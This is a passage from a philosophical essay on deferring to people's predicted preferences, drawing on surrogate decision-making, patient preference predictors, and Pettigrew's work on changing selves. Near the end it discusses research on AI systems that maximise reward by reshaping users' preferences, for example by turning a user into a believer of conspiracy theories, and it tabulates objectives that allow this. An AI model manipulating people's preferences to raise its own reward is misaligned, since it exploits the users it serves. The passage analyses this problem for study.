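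Pettigrew goes further than Grill, who defends respect only for preferences that people actually have. Pettigrew's view is also more demanding than the most-probable rule, since it requires strong evidence of how the person would set her aim, not just a slight edge in the probabilities.

That evidence will nearly always be statistical. The government finds that almost everyone with her income, age and family who has thought about retirement wants to save more, and infers that she would too. Pettigrew considers the complaint that this treats her as a type whose features determine her aims, rather than as an individual who freely chooses them, but he isn't persuaded. He argues that he can predict that a stranger will choose an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain without denying the stranger's freedom. Nearly everyone chooses the pleasure because there is good reason to, and all of them could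 have done otherwise.

The reply answers the charge that prediction denies freedom, but it is a weaker answer to an employee who doesn't have the predicted preference. The pleasure example is easy because hardly anyone is an exception and the reason is obvious. With pensions, though, two people with identical salaries can reasonably disagree about how much to give up for old age. The employee can grant that she was free all along and still object that nobody asked her, when asking would have been easy. The son has a much better excuse for not asking, because his mother is too ill to speak.

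Pettigrew mentions a second worry, that she would end up with the aim she would have chosen but for the wrong reasons. He answers that nudged decisions have the same defect, so anyone who tolerates it in decisions needs to explain why it is worse in aims. Barnes (2024) makes a related point in *Repudiated Preferences*. She describes a schoolboy who likes tinkering with electronics and would have become an apprentice electrician, but whose school nudges every pupil towards university. He goes, and comes to be glad of it, but Barnes thinks the school interfered with his planning of his own life. More generally, she warns that nudging people who have no preference either way may instil one in them.

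Pettigrew's condition would rule out this nudge, at least if the boy would have chosen the apprenticeship when asked. It is harder to find out what someone would say if asked, because the answer can depend on how the question is put. Pettigrew cites an experiment by Carney and Banaji in which people tended to choose whichever option they met first, and he notes that these people had no strong prior preferences. If the brother has no preference yet and would pick whichever unfamiliar brand his sister named first, then there is no single brand he would choose if asked. Anyone predicting his choice could only predict how she would put the question.

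### How well relatives predict

In medicine, the standard of *substituted judgement* requires a surrogate, usually a close relative, to make the decision that an incapacitated patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a factual question (what would the patient choose in these circumstances if able to?) and a moral claim (others should choose the same). The main alternative is to do what is best for the patient. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) points out that most people leave no advance instructions. Existing instructions often do not fit the situation that arises.

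Researchers can't check a prediction against the wishes of someone in a coma, so they usually describe a hypothetical illness to a patient who can still answer, ask which treatments he would want, and separately ask his surrogate to guess his answers. In one scenario, the patient has had a major stroke, is in a coma on a ventilator, and is unlikely to wake, and both are asked whether doctors should try to restart his heart if it stops. Shalowitz and colleagues, in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), reviewed 16 studies of this kind, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve their accuracy.

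Later evidence on discussion is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review, reports median agreement of 71 per cent, with a range from 33 to 100. It includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with markedly higher accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites findings that discussion mainly makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

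A high percentage of correct answers can also overstate how well surrogates predict patients' preferences. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) asked 200 patient-surrogate pairs whether the patient would want tPA, a clot-dissolving drug, or no treatment. The surrogates were right in 96 per cent of cases. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said yes every time would have been right in 97.5 per cent. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

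Statisticians correct for this with kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what the overall frequency of each answer would produce by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Here chance alone would produce 95.1 per cent agreement, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Across the study's four scenarios, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) asserts that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That is too strong as a summary of the 68 per cent figure, but nearly true for these strokes.

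Surrogates may make some of these errors even when they understand the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) suggests that partners may differ in their attitudes to risk without misjudging each other's wishes, which is Thoma's problem in real families. Other surrogates may not be trying to predict the patient's preferences. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates attended more to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

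### Statistical and personalised predictors

If relatives are often wrong about what patients want, a statistical rule might do better. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a very crude one. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if the treatment offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. They took the threshold from surveys of the American public and used no information about the individual patient. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. They think both scores were higher than the usual 68 per cent because these scenarios were easier. Many of the scenarios described the prognosis only in vague words, which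 the researchers had to classify as good or bad.

The proposal later grew into the *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler set it out formally in 2014. Large surveys would record people's age, religion, education, health, attitudes and wishes in various medical scenarios, and a statistical model would use these data to estimate what a given patient would most probably want.

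Such a model estimates how likely the patient is to have each preference but not how strongly she would hold it, so a hospital that simply follows the likelier answer is using the most-probable rule. In one survey that Shalowitz and colleagues used, 75 per cent of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose the other quarter would want it. Under the weighted rule, doctors should still keep a patient in such a coma alive if dying against her wishes would be more than three times as bad by her standards as being kept alive against them. Dying might be that much worse in a milder condition but not in a hopeless coma, and more surveys about which option people prefer wouldn't settle the question.

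Critics of the predictor repeat the complaint Pettigrew considers, that a decision based on what similar people want, even an accurate one, doesn't respect the individual patient. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a version meant to answer this complaint. It would be a large language model trained further on text by or about the patient, so that the prediction rests on her own words and history. They have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype. They quote a report in *NEJM AI* on a similar system, built by other researchers with somewhat different methods, which was up to 70.6 per cent accurate, about the same as human surrogates. This figure can't be compared with the crude indicator's 78.5 per cent, because the questions were different.

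Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues against predicting a patient's preferences with a model trained on her own writing. If her emails and posts show what she would want, her family should read them, because training removes information about whether she was joking, whom she was writing to and how long ago she wrote. If they show nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and produce something that sounds like her. Marchegiani would prefer software that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them to the family with their dates and context.

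Her proposal is safer, because relatives can see what the evidence is and when there isn't any. But the dilemma leaves out a common kind of evidence. Together, the brother's twenty orders are good evidence of a preference for smoking, though none of them states it. A patient's messages might likewise contain many small signs of how she feels about dependence but nothing about ventilators. Marchegiani could reply that a model must rely on what is true of people in general to get from such signs to a treatment decision. But the patient's daughter must do the same, because she has no other way of knowing what the signs mean.

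Nobody can fully verify any of these methods, as Earp and colleagues admit, because a patient who dies can't confirm the prediction and one who recovers may have changed her mind. They propose comparing relatives and software on the same hypothetical scenarios, and testing predictions on people close to losing capacity. Even a patient's own earlier answer is an imperfect standard, since about 30 per cent of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, according to the review behind *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

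Patients may also have preferences about who decides. Someone might prefer her husband's decision to a computer's even if she knows that he is more likely to get it wrong, and a rule of deferring to patients' preferences has to count that preference too. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates, 21 of whom supported using a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. A major theme of the interviews was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made.

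### Before or after the loss of capacity

Predictors and surrogates usually aim to identify what the patient wanted while she could still make decisions. Some patients who have lost that capacity still say what they want, and this may contradict their earlier preferences. Ronald Dworkin's example is Margo, who has severe dementia and seems happy. In the version that Toomey and Lewis's team use, she had asked not to be treated for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. She now has such an illness and asks for treatment. The traditional view in bioethics is that her doctors should follow the earlier preference because she formed it with full mental capacity.

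Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, tested whether ordinary people agree. They gave 1,445 American adults, aged 51 or younger, a two-part story about themselves, their best friend or a stranger. In the first part, the character is well and either wants or doesn't want treatment for a possible future illness, which is fatal if untreated but probably curable. The participants then watched a 30-second time-lapse video meant to suggest that years had passed. In the second part, the character is in their seventies with Alzheimer's disease, has the illness, and expresses the opposite preference, more insistently in some versions than in others.

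Most participants followed the later preference. When it was for treatment, 72 per cent did so, and when it was against treatment, 60 per cent did. They were less willing to follow it when the patient was themselves:

| Who the patient is | Followed a later request for treatment | Followed a later refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% |
| Oneself | 59% | 54% |

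Participants were also more likely to say that a stranger or a friend with dementia was still their "true self" than to say this of themselves. When the person had once refused treatment and now wanted it, 75 per cent said this of the stranger and 51 per cent said it of themselves. In most conditions, participants who thought the true self had survived were more likely to follow the later preference.

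Participants may have been responding to the patients' welfare rather than deferring to their later preferences. To keep the story plausible, the researchers described every patient who now wanted treatment as generally happy and every patient who now refused it as generally depressed. A participant who cared only about welfare could have treated the happy patients and left the depressed ones untreated, without considering their preferences. But welfare alone can't easily explain why participants gave the same happiness less weight when they imagined themselves as the patient. About four in ten wanted doctors to follow a refusal they made today, even if they would later be happy and asking to live.

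## When the decision changes the preference

Dementia changes what patients want regardless of what their doctors decide. In other cases the decision itself changes what people want, and then even a perfect prediction may not be enough to decide what to do.

Suppose the sister knows exactly how each choice will turn out. Her brother has half given up smoking, and today he would slightly rather stay off cigarettes. If he finds no carton at home, he will stop for good and be pleased about it. If he finds one, he will start again, and within a year he will be glad to be a smoker. Even with this knowledge, "his expected preference" could mean either the one he would have without the carton or the one he would have after finding it.

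If she goes by the preference he would have afterwards, she can justify either choice, because he will want the carton if she buys it and won't if she leaves it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) borrows the term *self-reinforcing* for choices like this. He also describes a *self-frustrating* choice, in which Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel she has had in mind for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would think the book poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, which the book would have met, and wish she had written it. Anyone who decided for Cheragh by the preference she would have afterwards would get it wrong either way.

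If the sister goes by the preference he would have without the carton, she should leave it on the shelf. But parents could hardly follow that version of the rule. A girl who never has piano lessons will probably never want any, so her parents would never arrange them. Sometimes both options affect the person's preferences. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses hearing parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve and are thought to work best if surgeons fit them before the age of three. A child who grows up with implants may value different things from a child who grows up signing, and the parents have to choose before they can find out which this child prefers. Designers of AI assistants have a similar problem. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), the right objective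 depends partly on which changes in people's preferences are legitimate.

There is more reason to follow a later preference if it comes from learning something. Strohmaier and Messerli separate such changes from fundamental ones, in which people come to want something different without learning more about what they already wanted. A boy who refuses pad thai may discover that it tastes good, and a parent who makes him try it has then predicted what he would think with better evidence. The brother has smoked for years and will learn nothing about cigarettes from another carton, so his later enthusiasm would be poor evidence that the view he holds today is mistaken.

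### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein's test for a good nudge is whether it leaves people better off as judged by themselves, but the test doesn't specify when they should judge. For many nudges, the timing makes no difference. A driver who follows her GPS to the airport wants to be there both when she sets off and when she arrives.

The timing does matter for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls *transformative experiences*, which change what people value in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. Becoming a parent is the usual example. Pettigrew, who spent more than ten years unsure whether to adopt a child, writes that he would dislike having less time for his friends. But he has watched some of them become parents and come to value time with their children more.

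In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) object that the test has no single answer for decisions like this, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. An official could nudge people towards parenthood or away from it and, either way, point to people who were content with the result. Pettigrew, replying to an earlier version of the objection, stresses that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. If so, an official could pass the test just by changing people's values enough.

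Paul and Sunstein suggest that evidence about welfare may settle such cases, though they see serious questions about whether anyone can compare such different lives. This may be good advice for a government, but it gives up the authority of people's own judgements, which was what made the test attractive. If the sister leaves the carton because non-smokers live longer, she may be doing the right thing, but she is no longer deferring to her brother.

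### Being glad afterwards

The same difficulty affects an ordinary way of making decisions. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman, in a 2009 article that Howard examines, imagines choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She predicts that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, so she works. Being glad here means preferring that things turned out as they did. Harman thinks the prediction is usually good evidence that working is best, because people are typically glad of what was best. Something other than the prediction, perhaps a deadline, makes working the right choice.

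This evidence can fail even when the later gladness is reasonable. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk, but she will have a different child. She knows that if she conceives now, she will come to love that child too much to wish for any other. Because her gladness would come from this attachment, it would not be evidence about whether to wait. Harman thinks the reasoning fails if the gladness would be unreasonable, would rest on misleading evidence, or would come from love for a particular person or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last of these might apply to the brother, who after some years as a contented smoker may be unable to identify with the man he would have been if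 he had given up.

Howard asks whether people can reason this way about others, as when a parent tells a child who hates the piano that she will be glad of the lessons one day. Gerald Dworkin defended a version of this in 1983, describing a parent's paternalism as a wager that the child will come to see its wisdom. Howard sees the appeal, because the parent has to consider the child's own attitudes and needn't settle what is objectively good for her. But Howard requires the child to endorse the decision itself, not merely like the result. If a father risks his son's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the son can be happy with the money and still think the gamble was unjustified.

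Even if a person later endorses a new preference, that may not help justify the decision that produced it. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to change a patient's philosophical belief. The patient later endorses both the new belief and the treatment, but Rawls thought this irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard thinks he dismisses the endorsement too quickly, because all values have causes, and parents shape their children's values without consent all the time. She agrees that an implanted approval justifies nothing. But if the patient developed new values over the years and could defend them with her own reasons, Howard thinks her approval could carry some weight.

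Howard's clearest example of the reasoning going wrong comes from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old circus clown recalled on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. Howard thinks the father obviously wronged his son, and that even if the father believed no life is better than a clown's, he could have seen a problem, because he was deliberately reducing what his son could become. A boy with few options may talk himself into being glad of the one he has, and the father could not know whether the gladness he predicted would be of that kind.

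Howard therefore wants the decision-maker to predict the person's attitude under every option, and to rely only on attitudes that are likely to be reasonable. The father should leave his son's legs alone because the son will be glad if he does, and there is no reason to distrust that attitude. A deaf child might be glad with or without implants, and be reasonable to feel that way in either case. The predicted attitudes then don't favor either option, and the parents have to decide on other grounds.

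The result for the brother depends on how he would come to be glad of smoking. If he would be making the best of a habit he couldn't break, Howard's comparison favours leaving the carton. If he could stop whenever he liked and simply enjoyed it, he would be reasonably glad either way, and the comparison wouldn't help his sister decide. Howard also writes mainly about children too young to have a settled view, whereas the brother already has a view, even if it is a weak one, and comparing his later attitudes leaves it out.

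Pettigrew makes this complaint too, and adds that whether someone is glad of a choice depends on the wrong comparison. He imagines a laboratory cafeteria with two menus. With the first, the diner takes a pill that makes her love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then eats the sorbet. With the second, she takes a pill that makes her hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and then eats the chocolate. Whichever menu she picks, she will then prefer chocolate to lemon, so if she thinks only about the desserts, she will be glad if she had the chocolate and sorry if she had the sorbet. But she should obviously choose the sorbet, because she will love it.

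Howard could reply that a diner who loved her sorbet has good reason to be glad of the whole meal, including the pill. That seems right, but the decision-maker then has to compare how much the diner would value each meal with the tastes she would have while eating it, which is how Pettigrew thinks people should make such choices.

### Averaging a person's values over time

Pettigrew treats a person as a series of selves, each with its own values, and the present self has to decide for all of them. The person's *local utility* for an outcome is how much she values it at one time, and her *global utility* is the weighted average of her local utilities over her life. Pettigrew averages only values. For questions of fact, the person uses her present beliefs, which should already reflect any evidence she had in the past.

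With just two times, now and later, and a weight *w* for the present self, the score of an option is

*w* × (its value to her now) + (1 − *w*) × (its value to her later, if she takes it).

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew uses global utility to repair Thaler and Sunstein's test. People should be better off as judged by their values over time, and not only by those they have before the nudge or after it. In his Happy Parent case, a woman now slightly prefers a life without children, but as a parent she would value parenthood enormously. In Unhappy Parent, she now slightly prefers parenthood, but as a parent she would value it very little. With a weight of ¾ for the present self and ¼ for the later one, the scores are:

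| Case and option | Value now | Value later, if chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent: parenthood | 8 | 128 | 38 |
| Happy Parent: no children | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent: parenthood | 128 | 12 | 99 |
| Unhappy Parent: no children | 120 | 120 | 120 |

So an official could nudge the first woman towards parenthood but not the second, although the first would rather not have children today and the second would. The results are the same if the weights are reversed, so that most of the weight later passes to the woman who has become a parent. Parenthood then scores 98 against 12 in the first case and 41 against 120 in the second.

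The present self would need nearly all the weight to change either result. If *w* is the present self's weight, the options in Happy Parent tie when 8*w* + 128(1 − *w*) = 12, so the woman's present preference prevails only if *w* is more than 116/120, or about 96.7 per cent. In Unhappy Parent, they tie when 128*w* + 12(1 − *w*) = 120, so her present preference prevails only if *w* is more than 108/116, or about 93.1 per cent. These thresholds are unusually high because the later values are so extreme. In a milder example from Pettigrew, Aneri is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. She values police work at 2 and conservation at 6, but training would lead her to value police work at 18. She should join the police only if her future self has more than a quarter of the weight.

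The results also depend on measuring a woman's values before and after parenthood on the same scale, which some philosophers doubt is possible even for one person. If we counted only how she ranks the options at each time, giving 1 to the option she prefers and 0 to the other, parenthood in Happy Parent would score ¼ and having no children would score 1. The case for the nudge therefore comes entirely from how strongly she would feel as a parent.

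### Setting the weights

Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires any particular weights. Following Derek Parfit, he suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present self. Selves may be connected by shared memories and beliefs, which usually fade with time, or by shared values. A past sacrifice can also connect them. A girl who gave up evenings with her school friends to study, so that she would have a choice of careers later, may have a claim on the woman she became, who now has that choice, even if their ambitions differ.

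One of Parfit's examples involves deciding for somebody else. A young Russian socialist, due to inherit large estates, signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one. Pettigrew takes the example to show that a large change in values weakens the connection between a person's earlier and later selves. He therefore suggests giving a future self less weight the further its values on the matter in question are from the present ones.

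The brother could make a similar request by asking his sister before his trip never to buy him cigarettes again, however much he begged. That would give her good evidence about how he weighs his present self against a future smoker. Without such a request, she has to predict his weights as well as his values. She could get the values right and the weights wrong, though with numbers as lopsided as those in Happy Parent, only a very large error would matter.

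She would also have to decide how finely to describe the outcomes. Pettigrew gives the example of considering whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If he distinguishes only between adopting her and not adopting her, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he also distinguishes an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one, adopting scores 0, because his feelings about each possibility would swing as he learned more about her. He proposes describing the outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of his selves will ever care about, which would be hard for a man planning his own life and even harder for his sister.

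### The same numbers for a harmful habit

The following test uses the values from Happy Parent but is not Pettigrew's. The brother now values a life of smoking at 8 and a life without it at 12. If his sister buys the carton, he will come to love smoking and value it at 128. If she doesn't, he will still value life without it at 12. With a weight of ¾ for his present self, buying the carton scores 38 and leaving it scores 12. She should buy it unless his present self has more than about 96.7 per cent of the weight.

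This looks like the wrong answer, because the carton would turn a man who would rather not smoke into a devoted smoker, and the only reason to choose it is that he would later want to smoke.

One reply is that the example leaves out his old age. Suppose he falls seriously ill at sixty-five, and the later smoker's quarter of the weight is split equally between the contented smoker and the sick man. The carton then scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.125 × 128 = 22, plus an eighth of the value the sick man gives a life of smoking. Leaving it still scores 12. She should leave it if he would value that life at less than −80, which he might if he bitterly regretted it. So global utility can count against habits that people come to hate. But some people who are ill from smoking say that it was worth it, and if he would be one of them, his illness doesn't change what she should do.

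Pettigrew's advice to give less weight to selves with distant values doesn't help either. To reject the carton, the sister would have to reduce the future smoker's weight to less than 3.3 per cent. But the future parent's values are exactly as far from the present ones, so the same reduction would also rule out parenthood in Happy Parent. The other kinds of connection may even give the smoker more weight, since in a year's time he will share nearly all the brother's present memories. The sister could instead ignore any values that her own act would create, but this would also rule out the nudge towards parenthood and bring back the problem of the piano lessons.

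To separate the two cases, she has to consider what the future self values as well as how much. Pettigrew lets a chooser do this when a self's values are morally abhorrent. In one case in his book, someone can either resist an oppressive society or learn to like it. Suppose she has three selves with equal weight, and the first two value the oppressive society at 2. If she resists, society will improve and all three will value it at 3. If she adapts, her last self will value the oppressive society at a higher figure, *k*. Adapting scores (2 + 2 + *k*)/3 and resisting scores 3, so adapting wins whenever *k* is more than 5. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, and one remedy he considers is to give no weight to a self who has come to value oppression.

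Read naturally, this exclusion doesn't cover a love of cigarettes. Pettigrew's examples of impermissible desires are desires to kick puppies and pull a cat's tail. He is an atheist but doesn't count religious people's values as impermissible, so he evidently doesn't exclude values merely because he thinks them mistaken. He also admits that the exclusion misses milder cases, such as people who change their values to suit a harmless but very different way of life and seem to have sold out. He handles these cases by giving less weight to distant values, but that can't distinguish the smoker from the parent.

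The sister could extend the exclusion to values that harm only the person who holds them. The future smoker's values would then have no weight, and she would leave the carton by 12 to 8. But to decide which of her brother's selves to count, she would need a view of what is good for him that doesn't depend on anything he values at any time. That is ends paternalism, even though she still calculates an average of his values. It also fits badly with Pettigrew's approach, which assumes that no single set of values is objectively correct. The exclusion would also be hard to confine to cigarettes. It would apply equally to the future values of a woman who would come to love mountaineering and might well die of it.

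The extension also fails if the brother has loved cigarettes since he was twenty and always will. Excluding every self who loves them leaves no selves to average, so his sister would have to decide entirely by her own view of his good. Pettigrew points out a similar problem in Richard Brandt's discussion of a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed. Brandt ignores the man's old values because they are past, and suggests ignoring the new one because it isn't "ideal", which Pettigrew says leaves no values to guide the decision.

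## How acting on a prediction can strengthen the preference

Those calculations assumed that the carton would make the brother love smoking. The second premise of the objection to deference is a similar assumption, that serving a preference strengthens it. This could happen in at least three ways, which are easier to see with something less addictive than cigarettes.

Suppose the brother is staying with his sister and slightly prefers coffee to tea. She makes coffee every morning because he is more likely to want it.

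Repetition may strengthen the preference itself. After a month of being served coffee, someone may have got used to it and find that tea tastes thin.

*Narrowing* takes away the alternatives. For example, a coffee drinker's sister stops buying tea because nobody drinks it. He may like coffee no more than before, but his preference is harder to revise because he never has the cup of tea that could change his mind.

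*Misread evidence* makes his sister too confident. If she counts thirty mornings of coffee as thirty signs that he prefers it, she forgets that there was nothing else to drink. The shop's records could mislead her in the same way. If she adds a carton of cigarettes to each of the next ten orders from his account, the share of orders that include them will rise from 90 per cent (18 of 20) to 93 per cent (28 of 30), although he chose none of those cartons. Her confidence strengthens his preference only indirectly, by keeping her buying the same thing, which continues the repetition and narrowing.

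She can undo narrowing by buying tea again, and she can avoid misreading the evidence by counting only the mornings when he could choose either drink. Neither step would reverse the effect of repetition. If a month of coffee has changed his taste, he will choose coffee even when tea is available, and her prediction will be correct.

### A toy model

The following model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let *x* be the brother's inclination towards coffee, from 0 (he wants only tea) to 1 (he wants only coffee). It starts at 0.55. Each coffee moves *x* a tenth of the way to 1, and each tea moves it a tenth of the way to 0.

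If his sister always serves the likelier drink, his inclination towards coffee rises from 0.55 to 1 − 0.45 × 0.9ⁿ after *n* mornings, which is about 0.73 after five mornings and 0.84 after ten. A guest who starts at 0.45 gets tea instead, and his inclination towards coffee falls to about 0.16 after ten mornings. The two men had nearly the same tastes when they arrived, but they now want quite different things because she deferred to both of them.

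A wrong prediction can also come true. Suppose the brother's inclination towards coffee starts at 0.45, but his sister thinks he prefers coffee. One cup raises his inclination to 0.505, so from the second morning on she is right. If she asks him then, she won't discover that she was wrong at first.

She could instead serve coffee with probability *x* and tea with probability 1 − *x*. Coffee moves him to 0.9*x* + 0.1 and tea moves him to 0.9*x*, so on average he ends up at

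*x*(0.9*x* + 0.1) + (1 − *x*)(0.9*x*) = *x*.

Over many guests like him, the average therefore stays at 0.55. But each guest drifts towards an extreme, because someone who happens to get coffee several mornings in a row becomes more likely to get it again. In the long run, about 55 per cent will want only coffee and the rest only tea. The drift is slow, and the average of *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest for people with no preference either way, takes about 69 mornings to halve.

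Tossing a fair coin every morning would keep most guests fairly close to 0.5, but it wouldn't be deference because it would ignore what they want.

These results assume that each serving of a drink strengthens the taste for it, and they are not evidence that this is true. People also get tired of things. If each serving of coffee or tea made the brother want the other a little more, always serving the drink he was more likely to want would keep his preference near an even split between the two.

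### What researchers have measured

Psychologists have long found that after people choose between two things, they tend to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran's paper on how AI systems change what people want, reports that later research found this most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. The brother's preference for coffee is weak.

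But the people in those experiments made the choices themselves, whereas the brother finds coffee already on the table. If people value what they chose because they infer their tastes from their own choices, the effect may be much weaker when somebody else chooses for them. The evidence therefore supports the premise better if the sister offers her brother a choice each morning than if she decides for him.

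Recommender systems, the software that picks videos, songs or products for people, could strengthen preferences in all three ways at once. They serve what people have clicked on before, leave out most of the alternatives, and learn from the clicks that follow. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a loop in which recommendations change people's behaviour, the behaviour changes their preferences, and both feed into the next recommendations.

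Direct evidence for this loop is limited, because the studies cited in this literature mostly measure something else. In one, researchers altered what 689,003 Facebook users saw in their feeds, and the emotions those users expressed shifted. In a randomised study before the 2018 American elections, people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. This study is more relevant, since polarisation concerns what people think and want. But the participants gave up the whole platform, including their friends' posts, so the study can't isolate the effect of showing people what a system predicts they will like. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that recommender systems make people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied. Narrower recommendations could produce that result without changing anyone's tastes.

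There is stronger evidence that chatbots can change people's minds than that deferring to people hardens their views. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tests whether a chatbot can make people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, comparing participants with a control group at three points in time, and concludes that AI systems can change core moral values. In both experiments, though, the chatbot was meant to move people away from what they already thought. A system that defers to people acts on what they already think, so these results don't show that deference hardens their views.

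A better test would randomly give some people only what a system predicts they will like and give others a mixture. After a few months, the researchers would offer everyone the same full selection. If the first group still chose more narrowly than the second, their tastes would have changed. If the groups chose alike, the earlier difference in what they consumed would have come from what they were offered.

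### Training a machine on changing preferences

AI researchers have studied this problem mathematically because they often train systems to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible. The usual methods treat those preferences as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues at Berkeley drop this assumption. In their model, a person is in some cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they evaluate what happens. Each action by the AI system can change both the world and θ, and each θ has its own reward function, a rule that scores every action and its result. A person can therefore give an action a high score today and give the same action a low score next year.

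In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the idea and scores the first theory at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at 100. If the system's task is to maximise the sum of the scores Bob gives in each round, showing him conspiracy theories produces a higher total than doing nothing from the third round onwards.

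Such a system can change Bob without its designers wanting it to. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by making the change. Enough later satisfaction will outweigh the person's initial dislike of the change, however strong.

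Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait scores well immediately but makes people trust the recommendations less later. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose it every time, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could choose, and find a fault in each:

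| Objective | Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Any change is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Early preferences become locked in, and later ones may go badly unsatisfied |
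| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help people improve on that course, and may still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
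| Privileged reward | Those the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which are correct, and pursuing them can lead the person to abandon them |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The brother's expected preference can mean the one he will have after finding the carton or the one he would have without it. The final reward roughly matches the first meaning, and the natural shifts reward roughly matches the second.

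The initial reward most resembles ordinary deference, and it can strongly entrench a preference. Suppose Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences. The system then does best by showing him more of them indefinitely. If he somehow stops believing them, it does best by drawing him back in, because only the earlier Bob's scores count. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, since if the system has kept him believing conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them. The system would again be misreading the evidence, although Bob's answers would be sincere in this case.

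The same objective can also make a person miserable while giving him what he asked for. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. The system encourages him to become one, as his initial preferences require, and continues to do so after he finds that he hates it.

ParetoUD, which Carroll's team designed, is meant to avoid all this by giving every possible version of the person a veto. What it allows depends on what counts as doing nothing, even when the person's possible preferences are the same. If the brother's cigarettes arrive only when his sister buys them, his present self can veto the carton. But if the shop sends a carton every month under a standing order, doing nothing means letting it come, and the contented smoker he might become can veto cancelling the order.

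These examples are small, and their inventors chose the numbers to make each objective fail. They prove that the failures are possible, as intended, but not how often they happen. Carroll and colleagues argue that real methods resemble the faulty objectives. Training recommender systems on engagement is close to using the real-time reward, and the standard way of training chatbots, on people's comparisons of their answers, is close to using the final reward. They also point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without settling which of a friend's changing preferences should count.

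### Putting a limit on influence

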